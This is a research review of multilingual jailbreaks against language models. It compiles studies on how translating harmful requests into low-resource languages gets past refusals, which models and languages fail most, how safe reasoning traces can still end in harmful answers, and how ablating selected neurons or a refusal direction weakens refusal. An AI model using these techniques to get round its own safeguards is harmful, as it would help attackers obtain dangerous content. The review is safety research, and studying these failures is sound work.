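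Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, got past GPT-4's refusals on 79% of harmful requests by translating them into low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English. A request counted as a success if it worked in any of several languages, so the rate for any single language was lower. The rate for high-resource languages was below 15%, according to the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

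In the same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail and tested it on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Without a jailbreak, both models gave unsafe answers to less than 1% of the English requests. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones.

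Deng and colleagues also calculated that an attacker who tried each request in every language would get at least one unsafe answer to 44.8% of requests from ChatGPT and 27.3% from GPT-4. With only high-resource languages, the rates would be 10.8% and 5.7%. Neither model wrote a reasoning trace.

### Does translation alone still work?

Translation alone now does little to increase harmful output from some newer commercial models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They used the 47 MultiJail requests with the best machine translations. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language (13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in isiZulu). Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages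 were small enough to be due to chance.

Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with 83.5% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili in 2023. That can't be the rate for plain requests, because ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine non-English languages to only 44.8% of them. The 83.5% must come from Deng and colleagues' other test, which added a jailbreak. Models have probably improved, but by less than the comparison implies.

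Small open models can still fail badly. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful requests in Yoruba, and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested HarmBench requests in ten languages and found English the safest for open models. The models tended to give unsafe answers more often in languages where they were less accurate on general tests (rank correlation of −0.70).

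The amount of training text in a language doesn't fully explain how safely models respond in it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) used human reviewers to check two models' responses to jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half of the responses from at least one model were acceptable, although far more text exists in Japanese and Korean than in Swahili. In Mandarin, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes added a warning but still gave partial harmful instructions.

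Uneven safety training may explain some of the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that when they do, they cover only a few high-resource languages.

### Reasoning models in Spanish and Basque

In February 2025, ten people spent six hours trying to provoke biased or unsafe responses from three models: o3-mini, the full DeepSeek-R1, and Salamandra, a non-reasoning 7B model from a Spanish government programme. *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models* (Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 670 resulting conversations.

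| Model and language | Conversations | Biased or unsafe (%) | Safety tests only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, Spanish | 349 | 29.5 | 35.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Spanish | 60 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Salamandra, Spanish | 181 | 43.1 | 54.2 |
| Salamandra, Basque | 80 | 67.5 | 83.3 |

Salamandra's rate for both languages together was 50.6%. R1 and o3-mini look almost equal overall because R1 did well on bias, with three failures in 27 conversations. On safety alone, R1's failure rate was 11.6 points higher than o3-mini's. But DeepSeek's servers were down much of the time, and R1 had only 30 safety conversations. The margin of error for the difference is about 19 points, so this study can't show which reasoning model was safer in Spanish.

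Only Salamandra's results allow a comparison between languages. Its safety failure rate was 29 percentage points higher in Basque than in Spanish, a gap too large to be chance if the conversations were independent. But all ten testers worked in Spanish and only three worked in Basque, so some of the gap could come from how those three tested the model.

o3-mini had a 29.5% failure rate in Spanish tests, and it gave unsafe responses to 1.2% of English prompts in a separate January 2025 comparison by Arrieta and colleagues. These figures do not mean that it was 25 times less safe in Spanish. The Spanish testers, who did not test any model in English, adapted their questions to the model's replies and counted biased responses as failures too.

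### DeepSeek in Chinese and English

DeepSeek-R1 was much more likely to give harmful answers in English than in Chinese. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test requests in English and Chinese, based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services. GPT-4o and a Qwen model judged the responses. The table shows the percentage judged harmful.

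| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 4.5 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 59.5 |
| Discrimination | 14.1 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
| Infringement of personal rights | 6.1 | 9.4 | 19.7 | 66.1 |

Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 points between the languages, but the gap is 39.8 points for R1 and only 3.6 for V3. V3 was even slightly safer in English on commercial misconduct.

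The choice of requests may explain some of R1's gap. Chinese rules require developers to prevent content that violates "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to avoid it mainly in Chinese. But the gap was just as large for infringements of personal rights, such as invading someone's privacy or damaging their reputation. R1 learned its refusals separately from V3, so the mix of languages in its safety training may also have differed from V3's.

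The language gap nearly disappeared when Ying and colleagues added jailbreaks. R1's attack success rate was typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. V3's was higher, reaching 95% to 100% in many categories.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A model may produce harmful output more often in another language because it is less safe in that language, because the language is harder for every model, or because particular requests changed in translation. In the Stanford study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing used to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

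Their formula gives the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt in a given language:

P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *θ* is the model's general safety.
- *δ* is how much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English.
- *β* is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
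- *γ* is how much harder the language makes prompts in general.
- *τ* is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language.
- *α* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose *α* is 1, *θ* is 1 and *β* is −1. In English the other terms are 0, so the model responds safely with probability σ(2), or 88%. If the same prompt is in Swahili and *γ* is 0.5, the probability falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If the Swahili version of this prompt also has a *τ* of 2, it falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%. A simple harmful-output rate would show both drops but could not separate their causes.

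The data alone can't fully separate *γ* from *τ*, because a harder language looks the same as a language in which every prompt is a little harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages and treated their *τ* as almost zero. They also assumed a small *τ* for most other prompts unless there was strong evidence otherwise. In simulations that resembled the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the prompts picked this way had a language gap, so the estimates of *τ* are approximate.

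The formula also gives each model a single safety score for all kinds of harm. This is reasonable for MultiJail, where models that refused requests for one kind of harm generally refused the others, but more doubtful for XSafety, the other multilingual collection the team used.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly smaller or faster versions. They ran each model with up to four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million responses in all. GPT-5.2 labeled the responses safe or unsafe, and its labels matched one human rater's 93.2% of the time and another's 96.6% of the time.

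The team tested the formula by using part of the data to predict the rest. For a new language, the formula ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. For a new family of models, the figure was 83.4%, lower than the 86.3% achieved by looking up the average rate for the same prompt in the same language. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting results in a new language than the behavior of another company's models.

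### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. GPT models more often had their highest rates of harmful output in Swahili or Javanese.

Several of the 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, so they are not independent examples. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. This is still more than a third, but the models come from only three companies.

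In a test with XSafety, 22 configurations were also least safe in English, this time out of 53. The set was different, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations. The repeated total is good evidence that English can be the least safe language, but the prompts partly determine for which models this is true.

Other studies have found the same reversal. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, English was among the least safe languages for Claude Sonnet, although it was the safest for open models. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tested open models in 59 languages, Llama failed most often in English. That seems to conflict with the 82.9% compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba, but that rate comes from a study that used different prompts.

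Zhang and colleagues don't know why the reversal happens. Better translations of MultiJail's English prompts were associated with slightly safer answers. They should have produced more harmful ones if the main reason were that translation weakened the prompts.

Averages can also hide inconsistency. Across ten responses to each prompt, models switched between safe and unsafe answers most often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, and least often in English. Testing only one response per prompt is therefore less reliable in these low-resource languages, and an attacker may gain more in them by repeating a request.

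### Grok with and without reasoning

Zhang and colleagues give separate rates for Grok's reasoning and non-reasoning versions in two languages, and the reasoning versions were safer in both. Across all Grok versions, responses were least safe in English and safest in Bengali.

| Grok versions | English, harmful (%) | Bengali, harmful (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 35.4 | 18.8 | 16.6 |
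| With reasoning | 10.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

With reasoning, the rate of harmful answers was 72% lower in English and 64% lower in Bengali. The gap between the languages shrank from 16.6 percentage points to 3.2, mainly because English had far fewer harmful answers to begin with.

Qwen3, by contrast, usually becomes slightly less safe in thinking mode. However, xAI offers Grok's reasoning and non-reasoning versions as separate models, which may also differ in their training or filters. The comparison shows that a reasoning model can be safer in a low-resource language too, but it doesn't prove that reasoning is the cause.

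### A test in 79 languages

The widest recent study found that many requests refused in English succeed in translation. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model handled safely in English, the average share that got an unsafe answer in translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model. Migone calls this the bypass rate:

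bypass rate = requests safe in English but unsafe in translation ÷ requests safe in English

This measure shows how often an attacker can get past an English refusal by translating the request. It excludes requests that already succeed in English, because they cannot show whether translation gets past a refusal. It is therefore different from the gap between the harmful-output rates in two languages.

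Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and 20 of the same 100 in Swahili, with 10 requests in both groups. The model is equally safe in both languages, with a harmful-output rate of 20%. But of the 80 requests it answered safely in English, 10 got harmful answers in Swahili, so the bypass rate is 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%. This rate leaves out the 10 requests that got harmful answers only in English. Because it can't fall below zero, it can't show that a model is less safe in English.

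Chance also adds to the bypass rate. If a model had a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, regardless of the request or language, its bypass rate would be 20% even though language made no difference. Sending the same English requests again and counting how many safe answers became unsafe would provide a useful baseline.

Conditioning on safe English answers also means that models are compared on different requests. Suppose model A answers 95 of 100 requests safely in English and model B only 50:

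| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 95 | 50 |
| Of these, unsafe in translation | 19 | 5 |
| Bypass rate | 20% | 10% |
| Unsafe in translation, all requests | 24 | 55 |

The last row is based on the assumption that requests answered unsafely in English also get unsafe answers in translation. Model B has half the bypass rate but more than twice as many harmful answers. The 50 requests it handles safely in English are probably the most obviously harmful ones, which it is also most likely to refuse in other languages.

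This problem occurs in Migone's results. Migone estimated the same quantity from the same responses using three versions of the conditioning, and nine of the ten models changed rank between versions. The range of 21.9% to 44.4% is therefore better evidence that translation often gets past English refusals than it is evidence of which model is safest.

Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues compared harmful-output rates, which combine changes in both directions, so a model can be less safe in English overall and still give harmful answers in Javanese to some requests that it refuses in English. Their ten languages also included only three of the most often studied low-resource languages.

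Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same study. The prompts came from AdvBench, MultiJail, HarmBench and two other collections, and some were controversial or safe rather than harmful. Commercial software translated them, people checked samples of the translations, and an automated judge labelled more than 210,000 responses, about 266 per model in each language. Unsafe responses were up to 25 percentage points more common in low-resource languages than in English, but some models had high rates in every language and changed by less than six points.

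Welo Data also found that the odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages, two large African families, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Odds are the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones, so the percentage of responses that are unsafe rises by less than the odds do. If 20% of responses in an Indo-European language were unsafe, about 29% to 32% would be unsafe in a language from the two African families. Welo Data sells multilingual testing, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious.

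Migone found that most models shared this pattern across language families, but warned that translation failures could explain it. The languages with the highest bypass rates may be the ones the translation software handled worst. Models differed in how strongly they followed the pattern, and these differences remained after every check Migone applied.

### Bad translations and misunderstood requests

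A bad translation can make a model look safer or less safe. If the request no longer makes sense, the model may give an irrelevant reply, which testers count as harmless. If the request becomes a harmless question, the model may answer it, and a judge may still label the answer harmful.

Marx and Dunaiski found evidence that nonsensical responses lower the rate of harmful output. In their longer test, they sent each model 55 conversations that had worked as jailbreaks in English. Machine-translated versions succeeded less often in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English, and more of the responses were irrelevant or garbled. Native speakers then improved the opening message and continued the conversation themselves.

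| Language | Machine translation, harmful (%) | Native speakers, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 |

The middle column shows the original text for English. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether a jailbreak works in a low-resource language, but better translation probably explains only part of the increase. The rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to correct. People could adapt to the model's replies, while the automated test sent fixed messages. The testers' skill mattered too, since success rates in isiZulu ranged from 29% to 79% between individuals. The native speakers also tested only three of the seven models, excluding Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had resisted best.

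Zhang and colleagues found examples of the opposite error in MultiJail. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed. One Bengali translation turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, and only 43% of the responses to it counted as safe, far fewer than the formula predicted. Another used the word for medicine in a question about selling drugs, which made it sound like a question about pharmacies.

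Such errors had little effect on the overall results, as translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but they can distort the results for particular kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that the prompts with the largest language gaps often concern physical crimes, with theft at the top. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 for theft have an average *τ* of 4.0, but at least seven of these are versions of the hot-wiring question. Without those seven, the average falls to 2.1, about the same as for discrimination (2.2).

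Some gaps remain even when the translation is accurate. Native speakers found a cultural mismatch in 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with very large gaps, such as a reference to US social security numbers or wording that sounded less threatening in the other language. Translated prompts may also differ from what local users would ask. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, prompts adapted to local culture succeeded less often than translated ones against most leading open models, but more often against Apertus-8B and a version of OLMo.

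Filtering out doubtful translations doesn't always change the results much. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HarmBench requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Keeping only requests on which two translation systems roughly agreed changed each language's rate of harmful output by at most 2.4 points. However, both systems can make the same mistake, and the test did not check for errors by the judge model.

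A model may also fail to understand a good translation. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok, because a confused reply would count as safe and could make English look worse by comparison. They recalculated the rate without these replies:

corrected rate = unsafe responses ÷ (all responses − invalid − blocked − not understood)

Grok failed to understand about 4% of the Javanese prompts and less than 2% of those in Swahili and Bengali. Correcting for this raised its harmful-output rate from 15.4% to 16.1% in Javanese and from 22.0% to 22.3% in English, so English remained clearly the least safe. The check could find only replies that showed confusion, so a refusal counted as genuine even if Grok had recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest.

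### Leading models in Hausa

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, avoided machine translation by having native speakers write requests in Hausa, a West African language. The requests concerned local problems, including fraud, homemade firearms, election interference and exam cheating. The researchers worded each of 60 requests in four ways, to be about the present, the past, the future or a mixture of times, and sent all 240 versions to three leading models in English and Hausa. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses.

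| Model | English, harmful (%) | Hausa, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.6 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6 | 72.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.9 | 55.4 |

GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, while the other two models were slightly safer in Hausa. Each difference has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so only the one for GPT-5.1 is clearly more than chance. Its gap was largest for direct requests about the present, where it gave harmful answers to 38.3% in English and 70.0% in Hausa. For questions about the past, the rates were 83.3% and 85.0%. The English rate was already so high that it could not rise much in Hausa.

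Said and Sani report that 35 (13.5%) of the 259 responses that were safe in English became unsafe in Hausa. This count must be too low, because GPT-5.1 alone gave 109 safe responses in English and 74 in Hausa. At least 35 responses must have changed for that model, and some changed for the others.

Developers' overall figures may not show gaps like this. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic summarises the model as slightly less safe than Claude Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The summary breaks the change down by subject but not by language. If 95% of a test's requests were in English and 1% of those got harmful answers, compared with 20% of the requests in other languages, the overall rate would be only about 2%.

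## Why can safe reasoning in English end in a harmful answer in another language?

A reasoning model can write a safe trace in English and still give a harmful answer in another language, because the trace doesn't fully control the answer. In one experiment, researchers took the traces that two models had written for harmful requests in English and gave each model its own traces with the same requests in six other languages. The models still gave harmful answers about as often as they had without the English traces. The reason is less clear, but the model may rely less on its trace in these languages, or the language of the request may make it less likely to refuse, whatever the trace contains.

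### Which language do models reason in?

Many reasoning models write their traces mostly in English, whatever the language of the prompt. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) reports this for GPT-OSS-20B and four Qwen3 models, although their final answers tended to be in the prompt's language.

Asking a model to reason in a different language often fails. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) told Qwen3-14B to think in Bengali, but almost none of its reasoning trace was in Bengali. When they supplied a Bengali opening for the trace, 91% of the trace was in Bengali, but the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 69% to 52%.

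Reasoning models do not always reason in English. In *HealMed* (2026), the medical reasoning model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B wrote mostly in Japanese in seven of nine traces for Japanese questions, and mostly in Chinese in all 15 traces for Chinese questions. All seven of its traces for Thai questions were mostly in English.

Even when a model reasons in English, its English safety training may not protect users of other languages, and translation is one possible reason. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English but sometimes make mistakes when they translate the question. A model that mistranslates a harmful request might fail to identify it as harmful.

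Reasoning in English doesn't always make the answer safer. In *Language Matters* (2025), forcing QwQ-32B and Qwen3 to reason in English instead of the prompt's language raised the rate of toxic output by 1 to 3.5 percentage points for Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish prompts, but lowered it for Russian prompts.

### Swapping the traces

Two explanations could account for harmful answers in other languages: the model might reason less safely about the request, or it might reason safely and then not act on its reasoning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested the first explanation on Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma4-12B:

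1. They gave the model a MultiJail request in English and saved its reasoning trace.
2. They gave it the same request in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali or Bengali.
3. They replaced the trace it wrote for this version with the saved one, and the model wrote its final answer.
4. GPT-4o judged whether the answer did what the harmful request asked.

As the table shows, the saved trace did not bring the harmful-output rate close to the English rate, which was 11.7% for Qwen3-8B and 4.8% for Gemma. It should have done so if poor reasoning were the problem.

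| Language of request | Qwen3-8B, own trace (%) | Qwen3-8B, trace from English (%) | Gemma, own trace (%) | Gemma, trace from English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.2 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Korean | 14.9 | 15.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Thai | 13.3 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Afrikaans | 15.6 | 14.9 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Bengali | 15.9 | 16.2 | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Nepali | 27.6 | 27.9 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

The average rate of harmful answers fell by 0.06 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 0.42 for Gemma. MultiJail has 315 requests, so across six languages that is one fewer harmful answer out of 1,890 for Qwen3-8B and eight fewer for Gemma. Even the largest change in a single language, for Qwen3-8B in Thai, involved only six requests.

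This is good evidence that mistranslation isn't the main cause, since the saved traces came from the original English requests. However, the average could also stay the same if some answers became safe while others became harmful. The reverse swap would help test the trace's influence. If the trace has little influence, an English request should still get a safe answer when the model receives the trace it wrote for the Nepali version.

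Traces have much more influence in mathematics. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues swapped traces between languages in a distilled 14B R1 model, Chinese traces raised its accuracy on Telugu problems to 87%, and Telugu traces lowered its accuracy on Chinese problems to 40%. The prompt's language still mattered, because with the same Swahili traces the model solved 33% of the problems in English and 26% in Swahili. In mathematics, the model can often copy the answer from the end of the trace, but to refuse a request, it has to act on a judgement. The swapped mathematics traces were also in different languages and varied widely in quality, while those in *ACTR* were probably mostly in English both before and after the swap.

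### Safe traces followed by harmful answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also counted how often a safe reasoning trace led to a harmful answer. On AdvBench-X, a translated version of AdvBench, this never happened with Qwen3-8B in English or Chinese, but it happened with 8.89% of requests in Bengali and 13.97% in Nepali. For Gemma, the highest rate on this benchmark was 1.73%, in Bengali. It is unclear which requests the Qwen3-8B figures cover, because they correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 315, the size of MultiJail, but not out of AdvBench's 520.

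The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's harmful answers on MultiJail did not follow a safe trace. This is all harmful answers minus those that followed a safe trace, assuming that both figures describe the same responses.

| Language | All harmful answers (%) | After a safe trace (%) | After another trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.7 | 0.3 | 11.4 |
| Chinese | 9.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Korean | 14.9 | 3.8 | 11.1 |
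| Thai | 13.3 | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| Afrikaans | 15.6 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| Bengali | 15.9 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Nepali | 27.6 | 6.7 | 21.0 |

In every language, most harmful answers followed a trace that was not safe. But in Korean, Thai, Afrikaans and Bengali, these answers were no more common than in English, and the entire increase in harmful answers over English came from those that followed safe traces. In Gemma, harmful answers after safe traces account for at least two thirds of the gap with English in every language.

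Nepali is different, because they explain only about 40% of its gap in Qwen3-8B. The original MultiJail doesn't include Nepali, so translation quality may have contributed.

A trace can also be labeled safe when the model didn't notice the danger. Zhang, Yu and colleagues told the judge in their training method to label a trace safe if the model refuses the request in it or writes nothing unsafe. If they used the same definition for these counts, the model may have missed the harm in some of the safe traces.

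### The think gap score

Zhang, Yu and colleagues suspect that models use their traces less when they answer in languages other than English. To measure this, they looked at the attention output, the information that a layer's attention heads gather for each new token. Every earlier token adds a list of numbers, or vector, to this output. Adding up the vectors from the trace gives *o*(trace), and adding up those from all the earlier text gives *o*(all). The trace's share is the ratio of their squared lengths:

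*r* = ‖*o*(trace)‖² ÷ ‖*o*(all)‖²

They average *r* over all the tokens in the answer and over the second half of the model's layers, which gives *R*. The think gap score (TGS) is the difference between the two languages:

TGS = *R*(English) − *R*(other language)

Suppose the trace's vector has a length of 3 in English and 2 in Nepali, and the whole output has a length of 5 in both. The trace's share is then 9 ÷ 25 = 36% in English and 4 ÷ 25 = 16% in Nepali, so the score is 20 points. A positive score means the trace contributed less to the answer in Nepali than in English.

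Languages with a higher score generally had a higher harmful-output rate. On MultiJail, Nepali had the highest score and the highest rate for Qwen3-8B, as did Bengali for Gemma, but the two rankings did not match for every language.

This is only a correlation across six languages in each model, and the cause could run the other way. Once a model has started a harmful answer, a trace that argues against it is of little help in continuing that answer, so compliance might lower the trace's share. The score also counts everything the model takes from the trace, whether or not it concerns safety.

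*ACTR* proves that a positive score goes with a weaker push towards safety, but only by assuming that the reasoning trace pushes towards a safe answer, that this push is weaker in the other language, and that everything else is equal. These assumptions include much of what the proof is meant to explain.

In mathematics, however, one model seems to have relied on its reasoning trace more in other languages than in English. Zhao, Liu and colleagues put a wrong number into the last sentence of a trace and checked whether the model repeated it. The distilled 32B R1 model did so in 12% of cases in English and 40% to 61% in ten other languages. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B seldom repeated the wrong number in any language, and copying a number differs from acting on a safety judgement. Still, the tendency to use traces less outside English does not seem to extend to every kind of task.

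### Disabling and training the selected neurons

A stronger test is to change the parts of the model that seem to carry information from the trace to the answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran 700 harmful requests, translated into six languages, with thinking mode on and off. They disabled each "neuron" (their term for a single row or column in the attention layers' weight matrices) and measured how much the model's internal representation of its answer changed. They selected the neurons that ranked in the top 3% on this measure only when thinking was on, and called them safety think neurons.

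The table shows the effects of disabling these neurons or training only them, compared with doing the same to an equal number of random neurons. The harmful-output rates are averages over seven languages, including English, on MultiJail. False refusals are refusals of safe requests from XSTest.

| Change to the model | Qwen3-8B, harmful (%) | Gemma, harmful (%) | Qwen3-8B, false refusals (%) | Gemma, false refusals (%) |
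|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Selected neurons disabled | 31.1 | 51.8 | – | – |
| Random neurons disabled | 15.9 | 9.4 | – | – |
| Selected neurons trained | 1.6 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Random neurons trained | 1.9 | 1.9 | 52.0 | 46.8 |

Disabling the selected neurons doubled Qwen3-8B's harmful-output rate, raised Gemma's more than sixfold, and increased the think gap score in all six languages. The neurons therefore help keep answers safe. Gemma's mathematics score stayed near its original level, so disabling the neurons did not cause general damage.

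But random neurons are a weak comparison, because the researchers chose the other neurons for their large effect on answers. Disabling neurons that affect answers just as much when thinking is off would show whether the link to the trace matters. The averages also combine English with the other languages, so they don't show whether disabling the neurons widened the gap between English and the rest.

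The training method, ACTR, rewards agreement between the trace and the answer. For each request, the model writes eight responses, each with a trace and an answer. GPT-4o-mini classifies each part as safe or unsafe, and the response earns a reward of 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely but changes only the selected neurons.

The method gives the full reward to a harmful trace followed by a harmful answer, so it doesn't directly favour safety. It presumably works because most traces are already safe and the answers tend to change to match them. The same method might make a model less safe if its traces were usually harmful.

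Harmful output also fell in four languages that were not part of the training. Qwen3-8B's rate in Swahili dropped from 62.9% to 1.3%. Gemma's average rate fell less, from 9.4% to 5.6%. Neither model's average accuracy fell in tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Training random neurons reduced harmful output almost as much as training the selected ones, but it led to many more false refusals. With random neurons, both models refused about half of the safe requests, compared with at most 6.4% with the selected neurons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues see the lower rate of false refusals as the main advantage of their selection.

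The training also did more than make answers follow safe traces. In English, Qwen3-8B's harmful-output rate fell from 11.7% to 0.6%, but safe traces followed by harmful answers had accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the original rate. Most of the drop must therefore have come from cases where the trace was not safe to begin with, perhaps because the training made the model's reasoning more cautious. The same change may explain part of the large drop in other languages, so that drop doesn't prove that a weak link between trace and answer was the original problem.

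### The language of the answer

The trace swap left both the request and the answer in the other language, so it can't show which of the two weakens refusal. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, varied the language of each separately in tests where models could open a web page. Each harmful request, taken from HarmBench, came with a link to a page that directly supported the harmful goal.

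In one experiment, the request was in English and the page was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. The researchers told the model to answer either in English or in the page's language. They compared 1,448 pairs of answers from GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping everything else in each pair the same. In English, 50.3% of the answers were harmful, compared with 57.4% in the page's language.

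The result holds under other judging methods. The share was 48.7% with GPT-4o as the judge and 54.1% with GPT-5.5. For the non-English answers, it was 56.3% when GPT-4o judged English translations of them. Just over half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

Unlike the gaps in *ACTR*, almost all of the increase came from high-resource languages:

- Chinese and Hindi: +12.3 points (95% interval 9.2 to 15.5)
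- Igbo and Swahili: +1.4 points (95% interval −2.2 to 5.1)

The second average hides a disagreement between models. GPT-4.1's rate fell by 21.7 points in Swahili, which offset increases in the other three.

The comparison also includes only requests for which the model opened the page under both instructions. The model saw the language instruction before deciding whether to open the page, so these requests may not represent all requests.

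Translating the request had a larger effect than changing the answer's language. Among requests for which the four models had opened the page when asked in English, the share of harmful answers rose from 45.2% in English to between 66.0% and 83.9% in six other languages. The models usually answered in the language of the request, so this increase combines the effects of the request's language and the answer's language. Translating only the page did not consistently raise harmful output.

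If reasoning models behave the same way, the request itself could explain much of the *ACTR* result. The Nepali request is still in the model's context when it writes its answer, even if its trace came from the English version. To check this, researchers could keep the request and trace in English and ask for the answer in Nepali.

A model can have a low harmful-output rate in these tests without refusing many requests. Nawal and colleagues also tested four open models with 3B to 14B parameters. Their rate of harmful answers fell by 13.3 percentage points when they had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, but an automated check classified only 17.9% of their harmless answers in these languages as refusals. In 79.2%, the model blamed language difficulties or failed to produce a usable answer.

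### Does the model fail to detect harm or fail to act on it?

Research on language models that write no reasoning trace offers two explanations for weak refusal in low-resource languages. The model may detect the harm but still not refuse, or the signal that leads to refusal in English may barely carry over to those languages.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue for the first. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

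They calculated a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages, using the same method as for the refusal direction. Scores along this direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, even where the models seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages.

Suppose a model refuses prompts that score above 6. In English, harmful prompts score about 9 and harmless ones about 2. In Khmer, they score about 5 and −2. The two groups are just as far apart, but both now score below 6, so the model doesn't refuse the harmful prompts.

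Aziz and colleagues then changed the scores directly. In high-resource languages, removing the direction from the models' activations almost eliminated refusals in Qwen and cut the refusal rate to below 15% in the other two models. In low-resource languages, adding the direction restored many refusals, but it took a larger amount than in high-resource languages. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

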